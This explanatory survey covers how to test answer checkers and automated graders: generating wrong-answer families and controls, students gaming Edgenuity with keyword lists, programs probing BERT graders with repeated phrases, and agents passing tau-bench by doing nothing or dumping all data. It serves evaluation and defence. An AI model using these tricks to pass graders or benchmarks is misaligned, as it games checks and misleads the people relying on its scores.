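To reverse the roles, a program swaps the two nouns on either side of a comparison or a verb. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) contains 108,463 sentence pairs that share most of their words, built with controlled word swaps and by translating sentences into another language and back. One example is "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". Human raters then judged whether the two sentences in each pair meant the same thing. That step matters because some relations work in both directions. If A is next to B, then B is next to A, so the swapped answer is also correct.

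One way to write a wrong answer is to put a negation before the main verb of the reference answer. The "wrong" label fails if the reference answer is already negative, since negating "Sound does not travel through a vacuum" again produces an unintended claim or an unintelligible sentence. It can also fail if the negation attaches to something other than the main claim, as in "Light travels faster, not slower", which is still right. It is safest to negate only reference answers that contain no negation, and to use "never" or "does not" instead of "not always", which might be true.

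To make shuffled answers, Ding and colleagues took student answers that had been marked correct and put the words in random order. A short answer may still be correct after shuffling. A two-word answer stays the same half the time, and "Faster than sound travels light" is an old-fashioned but correct shuffle of the reference answer above. If a question asks for a set of items, every shuffle is correct. Shuffling is safer with long explanations, but someone should read the short answers to check that they are wrong.

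To make wrong answers that are lists of key terms, Ding and colleagues collected nouns from the reading material and real student answers, then drew them at random, favoring the more common ones. They left out verbs and other content words because a random mixture might make enough sense for a human marker to accept. Such lists don't suit questions whose answer is a term or a list of terms.

One easy test answer is a copy of the question, which a program can also turn into a statement. "We see lightning before we hear thunder" shares no whole word with the reference answer, so every rule in the table rejects it. A checker is more likely to accept a copy when the reference answer repeats the question's wording or when the question names the options. Some copies are correct answers, such as the statement form of "Does light travel faster than sound?"

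A tester can write a response with several candidate answers by placing the reference answer among common wrong answers from student scripts, or among the wrong options of a multiple-choice version. Such a response fools containment checks and any extractor that chooses the candidate closest to the reference answer. *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write such responses instead. One prompt told the model to consider naming several answers if it was unsure. This doesn't guarantee a wrong response, because a confident model may answer correctly. The paper tested language-model graders, which were mostly not fooled. For a lexical checker, a fixed template filled from the answer key is simpler and gives a more certain label.

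A second prompt in the same study placed the most correct option near the start and the most incorrect one near the end. Its example names Madrid as the capital of Spain and then introduces Barcelona. The prompt presents both options as equally valid, so it tests contradiction, which is slightly different from withdrawal. In a real withdrawal, the second sentence should deny the first and assert something incompatible with it. "But I am not sure" expresses doubt without withdrawing the answer, and markers may reasonably disagree about it.

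To produce wrong answers for the numerical family, a program copies correct working and changes the last step. The 850 in the table is a plausible mistake, since someone might halve the distance as if timing an echo. The new answer is mislabelled as wrong if its number equals the original in another unit, such as 1.7 km for 1700 m, or falls within the permitted rounding. A related test changes the number as little as possible. Xin added one to reference answers and found that a checker with a tolerance of 0.01% accepted 10,001 for 10,000.

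The easiest place to find fluent but irrelevant answers is among the correct answers to other questions in the same exam. *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* (2025), a report on a competition in which language models set, answer and mark questions, recommends an answer that stays as close as possible to the source material but does not address the question. Ding and colleagues had GPT-2, an early language model, continue the opening words of student answers. They deliberately did not train it on the exam, and had already found that simpler models trained on student answers often produced correct content. A current model is much more likely to continue with the right explanation by accident, so it is better to have it answer a different question. A person still has to check that its answer doesn't also answer the original question. These answers are well suited to testing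 scorers that reward length and topic vocabulary.

Non-words test whether a checker has learned or been given fragments of words. "Lightra velsound fasterth" contains 13 of the 17 three-letter sequences found inside the reference answer's words. Ding and colleagues drew single characters at random. They also drew sequences of one to five characters in proportion to how often they occur in either general English or the student answers to the same question. They did the same with words. Including the shuffled, noun-list and GPT-2 answers, they used 25 methods and generated 1,000 answers with each. Random strings are almost always wrong, except when the reference answer is a single letter or digit that the string contains. Strings built from real fragments can resemble a misspelled correct answer, which a checker ought to accept.

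Every test set should include an empty response, a single space and a row of dots, since normalization may reduce the last two to an empty string. Most programming languages treat the empty string as part of every other string, so a rule that accepts any response contained in the reference answer also accepts an empty one. If the reference answer is option "A", normalization that removes articles can delete it, and the empty response becomes an exact match. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) tested near-empty answers by replacing student responses with a fixed string such as "Solution" or "I don't know".

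An empty answer can also earn credit because of how the task is designed. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned nothing succeeded on 38% of the tasks in the airline part of *τ-bench*, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. Some of the tasks were deliberately impossible, and the benchmark counted doing nothing as success. If a test includes unanswerable questions, the acceptance rule has to specify whether the respondent must state that there is no answer.

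### Matched controls

A checker that rejects every answer passes all eleven families of wrong answers, so the test set also includes correct answers, called controls, to catch it. Yin and colleagues found this problem in model-written checkers. On tasks where success depends on interactions with a simulated environment or on its final state, the checkers written by GPT-5.6-sol accepted 0.0% of the attacks but only 23.0% of the valid solutions.

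Yin and colleagues required each task's test cases to expose three dummy checkers: one that accepts every answer, one that rejects every answer, and one that accepts only the reference solution. A wrong answer exposes the first, any correct answer exposes the second, and a correct answer in a different form from the reference exposes the third. Anyone building a test set can run the same three checkers in minutes.

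The best controls are those whose correctness needs no human judgement. Xin calls a rewrite "certified-equivalent" if it preserves mathematical meaning by construction, such as adding a full stop after "1/2". Applying such a rewrite to a reference answer must give a correct response, so a checker that rejects it has made a false reject. Xin wrote 43 transformations in 14 groups, some of them equivalent, some disputed and some meaning-changing, and applied them to thousands of reference answers. The checkers' acceptance rates on the equivalent rewrites varied widely.

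*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) gives a control that changes only the notation. The reference answer to a probability question was 448/15625, and a model answered 0.028672. An exact-match checker rejected the decimal even though the two are exactly equal. A rewrite that rounds, such as 0.333 for 1/3, is a valid control only if the acceptance rule allows the rounding.

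Equivalence is harder to guarantee in ordinary prose. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) lists edits that should leave a program's output unchanged, including changes to capitalization, misspellings, abbreviations and switches between active and passive voice. Each can sometimes change the meaning. For example, lower-casing turns "Polish" into "polish", and swapping two letters turns "causal" into "casual".

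A language model can filter out some of the failures. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) estimates the probability that the original text implies the rewrite, and the reverse, and keeps the rewrite only if both exceed a threshold. Both directions matter because "Light travels faster than sound" implies "Light travels", but the shorter sentence omits the explanation. The filter is still only an estimate, and it would also reject useful controls. For example, "Because it's faster" is an acceptable answer to a question that already names light and sound, but on its own it doesn't imply the reference answer. Real student answers that two human markers have independently passed are a better source of such controls.

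A control is most informative when it shares the surface feature of a particular wrong answer:

| Wrong answer | Matched correct answer |
|---|---|
| Light never travels faster than sound. | Sound does not travel as fast as light. |
| Sound travels faster than light. | Sound travels slower than light. |
| Light travels faster than sound. No, they travel equally fast. | They travel equally fast. No, light travels faster than sound. |
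| 1500, 1700 or 2000 | Not 1500 or 2000 but 1700. |
| 5 × 340 = 1700, and half of that is 850. | 850 in the first 2.5 seconds, so 1700 in all. |
| lightra velsound fasterth | Lihgt travles fastr than sonud. |

A checker that rejects every response containing "not" or "never" correctly rejects the first wrong answer but fails its control. The last row reflects a trade-off that Ding and colleagues describe. Dropping character sequences makes a scorer reject far more nonsense, but it also makes the scorer reject correct answers with many spelling errors, which penalizes some groups of students more than others.

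The record of each test should distinguish a rejection from a crash, because otherwise a checker that fails to read an answer gets credit for rejecting it. Xin counts only the verdicts a checker returns, and separately reports the share of inputs that received one. In one of Ray's tests, a checker for structured software commands accepted none of 80 wrong cases, but it had failed to read any of them, and the set contained no correct case that would have revealed the problem.

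### Running two checkers on the same cases

Paired testing means running a permissive checker and a strict one on the same cases and reading every case where they disagree. Ray's version stores the intended label with each case, runs both checkers, and saves every verdict. The cases that the permissive checker accepts and the strict one rejects are the most likely false accepts, but a disagreement alone doesn't show which checker is wrong. For example, if the correct answer is 1700, a permissive containment checker wrongly accepts "1500, 1700 or 2000", and a strict exact-match checker wrongly rejects "The answer is 1700".

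Ray therefore treats the strict checker only as a stand-in for the truth. *StudyBench* (2026), a benchmark of science problems, shows how easily a strict checker can be assumed correct. It sent a language model only the answers that a strict rule had rejected. Of 6,720 verdicts, the rule accepted 739, the model accepted another 1,753, and both rejected 4,228. *StudyBench* reports perfect precision for the rule only because it assumed, without checking, that the model would have agreed with all 739 acceptances. A paired test should run both checkers on every answer.

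Two checkers can agree and both be wrong. Token F1 and a keyword checker both accept the wrong answer "Sound travels faster than light", so looking only for disagreements between them would miss it. The tester can still find the error because the answer was labeled wrong when it was written. When real answers have no such label, the tester should read a sample of the cases on which both checkers agree.

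Once the tester finds a wrong answer that the checker accepts, they rewrite it. If "Light travels faster than sound. No, they travel equally fast" passes, the tester can try a longer gap before the retraction, a different word for "no", or a retraction in the middle of a sentence. Ray automated this by keeping the wrong answers that the permissive checker had accepted and altering them further. The success rate rises steeply because this procedure discards the answers that the checker rejects, so the rate doesn't estimate how often the checker errs.

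Testers should make one repair at a time and rerun the full test set after each, so they can see which errors it removed and which controls it broke. They can also check the test set by deliberately introducing faults into the checker. Yin and colleagues disabled or altered one check at a time in their reference checkers, producing 1,410 faulty versions, and required each version to change the verdict on at least one test case. If deleting the negation filter from a lexical checker changes no verdicts, the test set has no case that depends on the filter.

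The person who wrote a checker is a poor choice to write all of its tests. In several model-written checkers that Yin and colleagues examined, the program had passed the model's own tests, but those tests included only solutions that the mistaken check already allowed. The same happens when a programmer writes a filter for "not" and tests it only on sentences with "not", leaving "never", "hardly" and "it is false that" untested.

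For this reason, some transformations should stay hidden from whoever repairs the checker until a final test. Ray's hidden transformations changed the surface form of a response while exploiting the same kind of bug, which shows whether a repair fixed the bug or only blocked the known examples. The tester should hold back whole templates, and preferably a whole family, because a random tenth of the cases would come from the same templates as the rest and make a much weaker test. Once someone uses the results to repair the checker again, those transformations are no longer unseen, and the next final test needs new ones.

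## Tests of school grading systems

### Edgenuity's keyword rule

When American schools moved online in 2020, many relied on Edgenuity, a platform with more than 300 complete courses for secondary school students. Privacy International's *Students and parents learn to game Edgenuity algorithmic grading system* reported that more than 20,000 schools were using it six months into the pandemic. The software scored short written answers automatically, though these made up only a small part of students' work.

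Edgenuity gave Lazare Simmons, a 12-year-old in Los Angeles, 50 out of 100 for his first short-answer history homework, seconds after he submitted it. His mother Dana, a history professor, looked at the correct answers it displayed afterwards and guessed that it was searching for keywords. Lazare began writing two sentences followed by every related word he could think of. The Independent's *Students uncover method to manipulate AI grading algorithm* quotes his mother as saying that this earned 100% on every assignment. The Curmudgucation blog post *A Seventh Grader Kicks Edgenuity's Dumb Robograding Butt* (2020) reproduces his answer to a question about how Constantinople's location helped it grow rich. He wrote two sentences about the city's position between two seas and on many trade routes, then added "Profit Diversity Spain Gaul China India Africa".

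Edgenuity had published part of the rule itself. On its help page, which The Independent quotes, the company said that an answer to certain questions earned 0% if it contained no keyword and 100% if it contained at least one. Other questions gave a percentage that depended on the number of keywords, according to a report in The Verge that Techdirt's *Students, Parents Figure Out School Is Using AI To Grade Exams* quotes. The one-keyword rule is about as permissive as a keyword checker can be. If "trade" were a keyword for the Constantinople question, "It had no trade" would earn full marks, while a good answer about merchants and shipping that contained no keyword would earn nothing.

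Much of the rest is inference, because the family worked out the method by trial and error, without seeing the keywords or knowing which rule applied to which question. Lazare's first score doesn't show how the answers were graded. A homework with several questions could come to 50 because each answer contained half the keywords, or because half the answers contained none and scored zero. The Constantinople answer is also weak evidence of a false accept, since its two sentences answer the question reasonably well and a teacher might have passed them without the list. To measure the list's effect, someone would have had to submit the same sentences without it.

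Older students gave better evidence, because some of them submitted text that was not an answer. Two high school students told The Verge that they often pasted the question into the answer box, and one said this had earned full credit "pretty much every time" for a whole semester. Another student recalled that when he had no idea of the answer, he sent batches of related words, which worked more often than not. These recollections come from a few students willing to talk about cheating, so they can't be used to estimate a false accept rate. But giving credit for a pasted question is clearly an error, and under the published rule it should happen whenever the question contains one of its own keywords.

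The company defended the scores as guidance for teachers, not a replacement for their grading. Teachers could review and change the scores, but students doubted that they did. One student told The Verge that if the teachers were looking at the responses, they didn't care.

Edgenuity has changed since the 2020 reports. THE Journal's *Plagiarism Checker, Speed Radar Features Added to Imagine Learning Edgenuity Platform* (2022) reported a new tool that compares submissions with internet pages and other students' work. The tool looks for copying, which doesn't include a keyword list that a student makes up. Edgenuity's owner, Imagine Learning, also announced an AI grading assistant for EdgeEX, a newer product that it describes as the next generation of Edgenuity (Imagine Learning, 2024). The assistant suggests comments that a teacher can adopt or edit. Imagine Learning's *Grading Assistant AI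 Tool in Imagine EdgeEX Accelerates Teacher Response Times* (2025) claims that teachers who use it return feedback about nine hours sooner on average, but this doesn't measure whether the comments are right. Edgenuity remains on sale, and a 2026 announcement on Business Wire lists updates to both products. The 2020 reports are evidence about that year's scoring rule and don't establish how Edgenuity scores short answers today.

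### Generated answers against two trained scorers

Years earlier, Higgins and Heilman had tried similar tricks on more elaborate scorers, publicly available systems from the 2012 short-answer scoring competition. Unlike Edgenuity's rule, these systems had learned from human marks. As Ding and colleagues summarize the result, the systems were still vulnerable to students who repeated their answer several times or added words from the question or general academic vocabulary.

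The much larger 2020 test by Ding and colleagues used ten exam questions from the same competition. The questions covered chemistry, biology, physics and English, and each was worth up to 2 or 3 points. A typical question asked how pandas and koalas are alike and how both differ from pythons. For each question, the researchers trained two scorers on 1,278 to 1,808 marked student answers. The simpler scorer used 10,000 character sequences, 10,000 word sequences and the length of the answer. The other was a neural network that read the words in order and received information about their spelling. The researchers then tested both scorers on the 25,000 wrong answers they had generated.

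On average, the simpler scorer rejected about 77% of the wrong answers and the neural network 53%, meaning that it gave them zero points. The other 23% and 47% earned at least one point. One point out of three is not a pass in most exams, and these figures don't show how many wrong answers received full marks. The averages also depend on the mix of answers. Eleven of the 25 methods produced strings of characters, such as "fcwowtpmqalwkjx", that hardly any student would hand in. The results for the realistic methods alone are a better guide to how often cheating would succeed.

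Both scorers accepted more of the answers built from student vocabulary than of those built from general English, so a student who knows the topic's words but not the answer is more likely to be marked correct than one who types at random. The simpler scorer had the most trouble rejecting shuffled correct answers, and accepted up to 60% of them. Shuffling breaks up most of the longer word sequences but keeps every word of the correct answer, and the scorer's features included single words. The test did not include fluent sentences with the roles reversed or a "not" inserted, so it doesn't measure how often the scorers reject the most plausible wrong answers.

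On one chemistry question, the simpler scorer gave points to more than 90% of the answers made of random characters, and it marked "nswvtnvakgxpm" as fully correct. The researchers found that the top features of the accepted strings were the character pairs "ns", "nv" and "kg", all of which appear in that string. In real answers, these pairs come from terms that good answers tend to contain, such as "constant", "investigation" and "kg" for kilogram. During training, a pair such as "kg" almost always came with a sensible statement about mass, so the scorer did not learn that the letters alone are worthless.

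Such coincidences are common in longer strings. In a string of 200 characters drawn evenly from the 26 letters and the space, any particular pair appears about 24% of the time, and at least one of these three appears about 56% of the time. If a scorer rewards dozens of pairs, nearly any string will contain some of them. The length feature did not help the scorer reject the random strings, because the researchers made them as long as an average student answer. On the physics question, the neural network also accepted more than 90% of the random character strings.

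### What each countermeasure costs

Ding and colleagues tried several repairs, mostly on the simpler scorer. All of them had a price or achieved little.

| Repair | Effect on generated wrong answers | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Add grammatical relations between words as features | Rejection rises by less than 2% | Extra processing for a very small gain |
| Remove character sequences and single words | The scorer rejects nearly all answers of most types | Correct answers with many spelling errors fail |
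| Add shuffled answers to the training data | The scorer rejects most of them, including other types | Slightly worse agreement with human marks |
| Send answers with many non-words to a teacher | Catches most character strings | Flags about 3.6% of real answers |
| Send answers with any word unknown from training to a teacher | Catches more than the non-word filter | Flags more than half of real answers |

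After the researchers removed character sequences and single words, the scorer used only sequences of two to five words and the answer's length. A random string contains no such sequence, so it earns no credit. The change worked less well against answers assembled from word sequences, and a little under 40% of those still earned credit. Some of them consist of phrases cut from real student answers, which the scorer still counts. The neural network improved less. Without its character input, it rejected about 15% more of the character-sequence answers and random words, but it remained vulnerable to most of the other types.

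Training on shuffled answers was the best of the repairs. The researchers added 1,000 generated answers to the training data. A shuffled answer has exactly the same words as a correct one but deserves no marks, so the scorer can no longer rely on the words alone. The repair also helped with types of wrong answer that were not in the training data, and it did the least damage to the scorer's marks on real answers. It still didn't make the scorer safe, because students can also write grammatical but irrelevant sentences, which are quite different from shuffled answers.

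Removing character sequences is easy and effective, but it raises a fairness concern because those sequences let a scorer recognize misspelled words. "Bambboo", for example, contains "bam", "amb" and "boo", three of the four three-letter sequences in "bamboo". According to earlier work that Ding and colleagues cite, artificial spelling errors at rates of up to 50% in each answer had no significant effect on the performance of a scorer that used character sequences.

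The nonsense answer "Boo bam amb" contains the same three letter sequences as the misspelling "bambboo", so a scorer that only checks which sequences occur will treat them the same. Accepting both gives marks for gibberish, while rejecting both denies marks to a student who knew the answer but can't spell it. Rejection also affects some groups more than others, such as dyslexic students and second-language writers. In a science test, where spelling isn't supposed to count, rejecting the misspelling is a worse error than awarding a point for a string that almost nobody would submit.

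Sending suspicious answers to a teacher avoids this choice in principle, since a flagged student loses nothing until a person has read the answer. The non-word filter would flag roughly 190 of the 5,224 real answers in the competition's test set, a manageable number to review. The stricter filter would flag more than half of the test set, because a single misspelling that never occurred in training is enough. Some commercial products take a similar approach with essays. MY Access!'s *Updating Scores on Flagged Writing Assigned by Teachers* (2026) describes flags for too many unknown words and for major syntax errors. Teachers can then replace the automatic score on work they assigned. A non-word filter does not catch keyword lists such as "Profit Diversity Spain Gaul China India Africa", which contain only ordinary words and place names.

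### An anatomy exam with a narrow vocabulary

Word matching should work best on questions with few correct answers. *Automated Grading of Anatomical Objective Structured Practical Exams Using Decision Trees* (Bernard, Sonnadara and colleagues, 2021) tested this on a university exam in which students name a structure marked with a pin in an anatomical image and answer questions about it. The study used 368 submissions from the winter of 2020, with 54 questions each, that four experts had already graded.

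For every question, a program built a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no checks for single words. When the right answer was "papillary muscles", the tree checked for "muscles" and then for "papillary". If it found both, it checked for "atrial", because the experts had marked "atrial papillary muscles" wrong. The tree can learn such a check only if some student in the training data made that mistake.

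The trees agreed with the experts on an average of 94.49% of answers, and on at least 90% for 47 of the 54 questions. Easy questions can inflate this average, so Bernard and colleagues looked separately at questions that 40% to 60% of students had answered correctly. Accepting every answer to these questions would be right at most 60% of the time, but the trees averaged 93.9% agreement.

In one of its errors, the tree accepted "contract av valves closed" as an answer to a question about what the papillary muscles do. Pressure in the ventricles closes the valves between the chambers of the heart, and the papillary muscles stop the closed valves from being pushed back the wrong way. The experts had accepted "keep av valves closed" from another student. The two answers differ only in their first word, and the tree had learned to associate "closed", which appears in both, with correct answers.

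That question asked students to describe a function, which they can do in many ways, while most naming questions have one or two acceptable terms. Bernard and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the number of different words in the answers rose (correlation about −0.7). They advise examiners to write questions that call for a short technical answer, but admit that such questions may not be the best for learning. The 94% figure is also based on answers from students who expected a person to read their work, so it doesn't show how well the trees would grade answers written to fool them.

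### Students and programs that probe a neural grader

By 2020, researchers were building graders on BERT, an early language model that developers can train further for a particular task. BERT uses word order and context, so in principle it can distinguish a claim from its reverse. One BERT-based grader had reportedly outperformed human markers, in that its grades correlated more closely with the official marks than an individual marker's did. In *Fooling it* (2020), Filighera, Steuer and Rensing gave students in a university course on educational technology a reproduction of this grader and asked them to find answers that it graded wrongly.

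For a week, the students could type answers into a web page and see the grader's verdict on each. They knew that the grader used BERT but could not see its inner workings. They submitted 620 answers, one of which was an attempt to run code on the server. The researchers excluded it because it attacked the software and not the grading. For each of the other answers, the students also gave the verdict they thought was right, and the researchers treated that as the correct one.

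The grader accepted 44 of 328 incorrect answers, or 13.4%. It did worse on answers that directly contradicted the reference answer, accepting 10 of 29. It accepted these wrong answers even though it was strict enough to reject half of the correct ones (132 of 262). For a question about why a seed's root grows first, the reference answer was that the root takes up water for the plant. The grader accepted "plant water" and even "Because Chewbacca eats plant water", but rejected "Because the seed needs liquid". Six of the 14 students who commented on the grader noticed that it relied on keywords.

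Filighera and colleagues consider 13.4% a lower bound on what the students could do, because the students tended to stop submitting wrong answers once they had found a trick that worked. The figure does not predict results on an ordinary exam, where students can't try again after every verdict. The result is uncomfortable because the students needed so little. The grader had seen the seed question during training, most of the students were not specialists in language processing, and a week of yes-or-no feedback was enough. Any school that uses the same grader for practice exercises and for the exam gives its students that feedback.

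A program can do this probing much faster. Condor and Pardos, in *Auditing an Automatic Grading Model with deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), trained another BERT grader on answers to a middle school question about sound, which asked how the pitch changes when someone taps a full glass of water instead of an empty one. On answers it had not seen, the grader agreed well with human marks, with a weighted kappa of 0.79. They then trained a second program to revise student answers so that the grader would score them higher. It learned by trial and error, and for each revision it received

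reward = 3 × (new expected score − old expected score) − 1

where the expected score is the average of the possible marks, weighted by the probability that the grader gives each of them. A revision therefore paid off only if it raised the expected score by more than a third of a point. The program could delete a fifth of the answer or add a ready-made phrase at the beginning or the end, up to eight times.

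In one experiment, all ten phrases available to the program were useless or false, though they used relevant vocabulary. The program could still reach a high score. In the most successful 5% of its attempts, it needed about three revisions on average, and 84.3% of those revisions added "sound is more dense", a misconception listed in the marking guide. This phrase probably worked because "more dense" also occurs in correct answers, which point out that water is denser than air.

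Repeating phrases also worked. In that experiment, 86.6% of the successful sequences used some phrase more than once. Even when the program had ten correct phrases to choose from, 26% of its best sequences repeated one. One high-scoring answer contained "water has more mass" four times around a student's muddled sentence. Higgins and Heilman reported the same weakness in 2014, before BERT existed.

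These percentages come from the best attempts of a program searching for weaknesses on a single question, so they are not error rates. When the program could choose between correct and useless phrases, it chose correct ones about 90% of the time in its best attempts, which suggests that the grader rewarded real content more reliably. Condor and Pardos planned to give the exploits lower marks and add them to the grader's training data, much as Ding and colleagues had done with shuffled answers.

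### Whether a teacher would notice

Edgenuity answered its critics by pointing to teacher review, which would catch most of the tricks described so far. A teacher would immediately notice a list of nouns or a sentence repeated four times. The attack that inserts adjectives and adverbs into wrong answers is meant to be harder to spot, because a student can explain an odd adverb as a matter of style.

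Researchers tested whether adding adjectives and adverbs to wrong answers could fool automated graders. They took common ones from a collection of English texts and removed words such as "not" that could make a wrong answer right. They put the remaining words in front of the nouns and verbs of wrong answers that a grader had correctly rejected, and recorded which insertions changed the verdict. They tested the language models BERT and T5 on school science answers and other collections of sentence pairs, and accuracy fell by 8 to 22 percentage points. A student could collect successful words from practice exercises in the same way and memorize them for the exam, but would probably do less well than the attack, which could try many insertions on each answer.

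Most of the words that worked best were either much more common in correct training answers than in wrong ones or very rare in the training data. Correct answers contained 1.1 adjectives on average and wrong ones 0.8, a difference that has little to do with science. A grader that learns this difference can also be unfair to honest students, such as children with a language disorder who use fewer adjectives.

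BERT's predictions for many of the vulnerable answers were uncertain from the start. It typically gave these answers a probability of 0.45 to 0.65 of being incorrect, compared with 0.8 to 1 for most answers. A school could send such uncertain cases to a teacher, as Bernard and colleagues also suggest for their trees, but this only helps if the teacher grades them correctly.

Seven experienced university graders judged 30 short science answers. Four saw the original wrong answers and three saw versions with inserted words. The graders found the altered answers less natural, but no more correct or suspicious. They wanted to act on suspected cheating in 14 of 120 judgements on the original answers and 5 of 90 on the altered ones. With seven graders, none of them a native English speaker, the study could easily have missed a small effect. Still, the graders recognized that the altered answers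 were wrong, so a teacher who reads and marks them would probably withhold credit without noticing the attempt to fool the automated grader.

The graders hardly agreed on which answers looked like cheating. Those who saw the unaltered answers tended to be more suspicious of wrong or awkwardly written ones. Nobody had shown them what an attempt to fool the software looks like, and without better clues they suspected the weaker students and those with poor English.

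## Tests of checkers for language-model answers

A school can ask a teacher to review a doubtful mark, but benchmarks and training runs produce far too many answers for human review, so the checker's decision is usually final. Researchers have tested these checkers on short factual questions, tasks that a model carries out with software tools, and mathematics.

### Factual questions

Wang and colleagues built a set of 24,790 human verdicts on model answers. The questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, and TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions. Mostly in April 2023, the researchers put them to GPT-3.5, ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4, Bing Chat and a system that retrieved passages and produced a short answer from them. They labelled every answer themselves, and a second reading of 500 answers from each system on each collection agreed closely with the first (kappa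 of at least 0.86).

Before labelling, 590 of the 3,610 search questions were removed because their answers change over time or their recorded answers were unusable. One question asked in which season of *Gossip Girl* a character dies, and its reference answer was a single opening bracket. A containment match would accept any response that includes an opening bracket. If the checker strips punctuation first, the reference answer becomes empty and every response passes. The error rates below therefore describe a cleaned set of questions, and a lexical checker would probably do worse on the original set.

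On the search questions, word matching accepted about 4% of the wrong answers (1.1% of all answers) and rejected about 20% of the correct ones (14.7% of all answers). On the quiz questions, it rejected only about 10% of the correct answers, perhaps because quiz answers tend to be names with few variants.

The false accepts came mainly from two systems, Bing Chat and ChatGPT-3.5. The precision and recall reported for each system imply that word matching accepted about 8% of Bing Chat's wrong answers and 9% of ChatGPT-3.5's, but about 1% or less of those from three other systems. The samples of 100 errors per system had suggested 2% to 5% for containment, but the figures from the full data are more reliable because they don't depend on a handful of sampled cases.

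Wang and colleagues sorted those 500 sampled errors, all from the search questions, into five categories:

| Category | Errors out of 500 | Range per 100, by system | Reference answer | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 204 | 29–60 | Photosynthesis | the photosynthetic process |
| Partial match | 121 | 10–48 | Leonardo da Vinci | Leonardo |
| Synonym | 98 | 12–37 | Physician | A medical practitioner |
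| Different structure | 54 | 4–16 | 8 September 2010 | September 8, 2010 |
| Misleading context | 23 | 1–6 | F. Scott Fitzgerald | a sentence that only calls him Hemingway's friend |

Only the last category consists of false accepts. The mix of errors depends on how a system writes. The retrieval system's answers averaged about 5 tokens (words or pieces of words), and 48 of the 100 errors in grading them were partial matches. ChatGPT-4's answers averaged about 40 tokens, and 60 of the errors in grading them were paraphrases. Listing the short forms of names as extra reference answers would therefore fix many of the errors on the retrieval system's answers but few of those on ChatGPT-4's.

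The labelling rules affect which acceptances count as false. If a response gave a direct answer and then an explanation, the annotators judged only the direct answer. A response that answered correctly and then contradicted itself could therefore be labelled correct, and accepting it would not count as an error for word matching. The annotators also marked misspelled answers wrong, which many teachers would not do.

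These percentages are out of date because newer models have replaced all five systems and write differently. More recent evidence is less complete. For example, *On the Tip of the Tongue* found a gap in scores between exact match and a language-model judge, but the gap doesn't show how often either checker is wrong. The kinds of error should persist because they follow from the matching rule, but their frequencies need to be measured again on answers from the model being tested.

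### Agents that pass by doing nothing

An agent's task often ends in a changed record instead of a written answer. In *τ-bench*, a simulated customer asks for a refund, for example, and the agent looks up and edits database records. The grader compares the final database with the expected one. On some tasks it also searches the agent's messages for required text.

Zhu and colleagues ran an agent that did nothing, and it passed 38% of the airline tasks. Most of these were requests that the airline's rules forbid. If a customer wants a refund on a non-refundable ticket, a competent agent checks the ticket and refuses, which leaves the database unchanged. The do-nothing agent also leaves it unchanged, so the grader passes both. On the retail tasks, where fewer requests are impossible, the do-nothing agent passed 6%.

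The researchers also tried an agent that output all the data it could reach, which passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks. Some tasks require only a trivial string, such as "4", which a dump of the whole database will contain. This agent beat the silent one by only 2 percentage points on airline tasks, which is one task out of 50, and by 3.6 on retail. Containment matching thus accounts for a small part of the problem. On most of the tasks that the silent agent passed, the grader had no required text to match.

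In the talk *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu compared the silent agent's 38% with 35% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high. The *τ-bench* project page lists higher scores for some agents, including 42% for one based on GPT-4o and 46% for one based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the page also reports how often an agent succeeds on the same task four times in a row, a measure meant to reward reliability. On that measure, those two agents drop to 20% and 22.5%, while the silent agent stays at 38% because it does the same thing every time.

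The project page now directs users to a successor, τ²-bench, which includes code fixes but still has this gap. *Veritas* (2026), a study of automatically built checkers, found 24 airline tasks in τ²-bench whose reference solution changes nothing in the database. On 23 of them, the grader also requires no particular information in the agent's messages, so an agent that does nothing receives full marks. *Divergent Paths* (2026) reports that the official airline set has 50 tasks. If *Veritas* used the whole set, an agent that does nothing passes 46% of it.

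The checker could require a phrase such as "non-refundable" in the agent's messages. It would then reject the silent agent, but it would accept "Good news, your ticket is not non-refundable." An agent would be less likely to pass by accident if the checker required it to look up the ticket before refusing a refund, but passing still wouldn't show that the agent told the customer the right thing.

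Princeton University hosts a leaderboard that dropped faulty tasks instead. According to its *Benchmark* page for the original airline set, 24 of the 50 tasks have known problems, and a *Benchmark* page for the cleaned version describes the remaining 26. The listed problems include wrong answer keys, keys that contradict the airline's policy, and requests that refer to past dates. A task without these faults can still pass an agent that does nothing, so a cleaned set still needs a trial run with such an agent.

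### String matching on web tasks

*WebArena* (2023) gives agents tasks on working copies of websites, such as finding a fact in a shop's records or publishing a post. *WebChoreArena* (2025), which reuses WebArena's grading, describes three ways of checking a written answer: exact match, containment of the expected text, and a language model that compares meanings. Zhu and colleagues point out that an agent can pass the containment check by listing the contents of a page.

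They write in their introduction that problems in string matching inflate agents' scores by 5.2%. In their detailed findings, they give a range of 1.4% to 5.2% and attribute it to both string matching and the language-model judge, so the share due to string matching alone is unclear. Their worked example is a mistake by the judge. The question was how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to the airport, and the reference answer was 63 minutes. The judge accepted an agent's answer of 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, which add up to 53.

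A later version called WebArena-Verified replaced much of the grading. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes its tasks and reference answers as audited and its checkers as deterministic. For tasks that change a website, the new checker inspects the requests the agent's browser sends. This is stricter than looking for text on a page, but it introduced a new kind of false rejection. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) tested an agent that uses the sites' APIs instead of clicking. The agent could create the requested forum post and still fail because it never sent the browser request the checker expected.

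*TimeWarp* (2026), another web benchmark, kept string matching but made it stricter. Its containment check respects word boundaries, so "10" no longer matches inside "100". It requires numbers to match exactly unless the task allows a tolerance, and it can list words that an answer must not contain. When a task uses several of these checks, the answer has to pass them all. A list of forbidden words can catch an agent that reports every candidate, if the list includes at least one of the wrong candidates.

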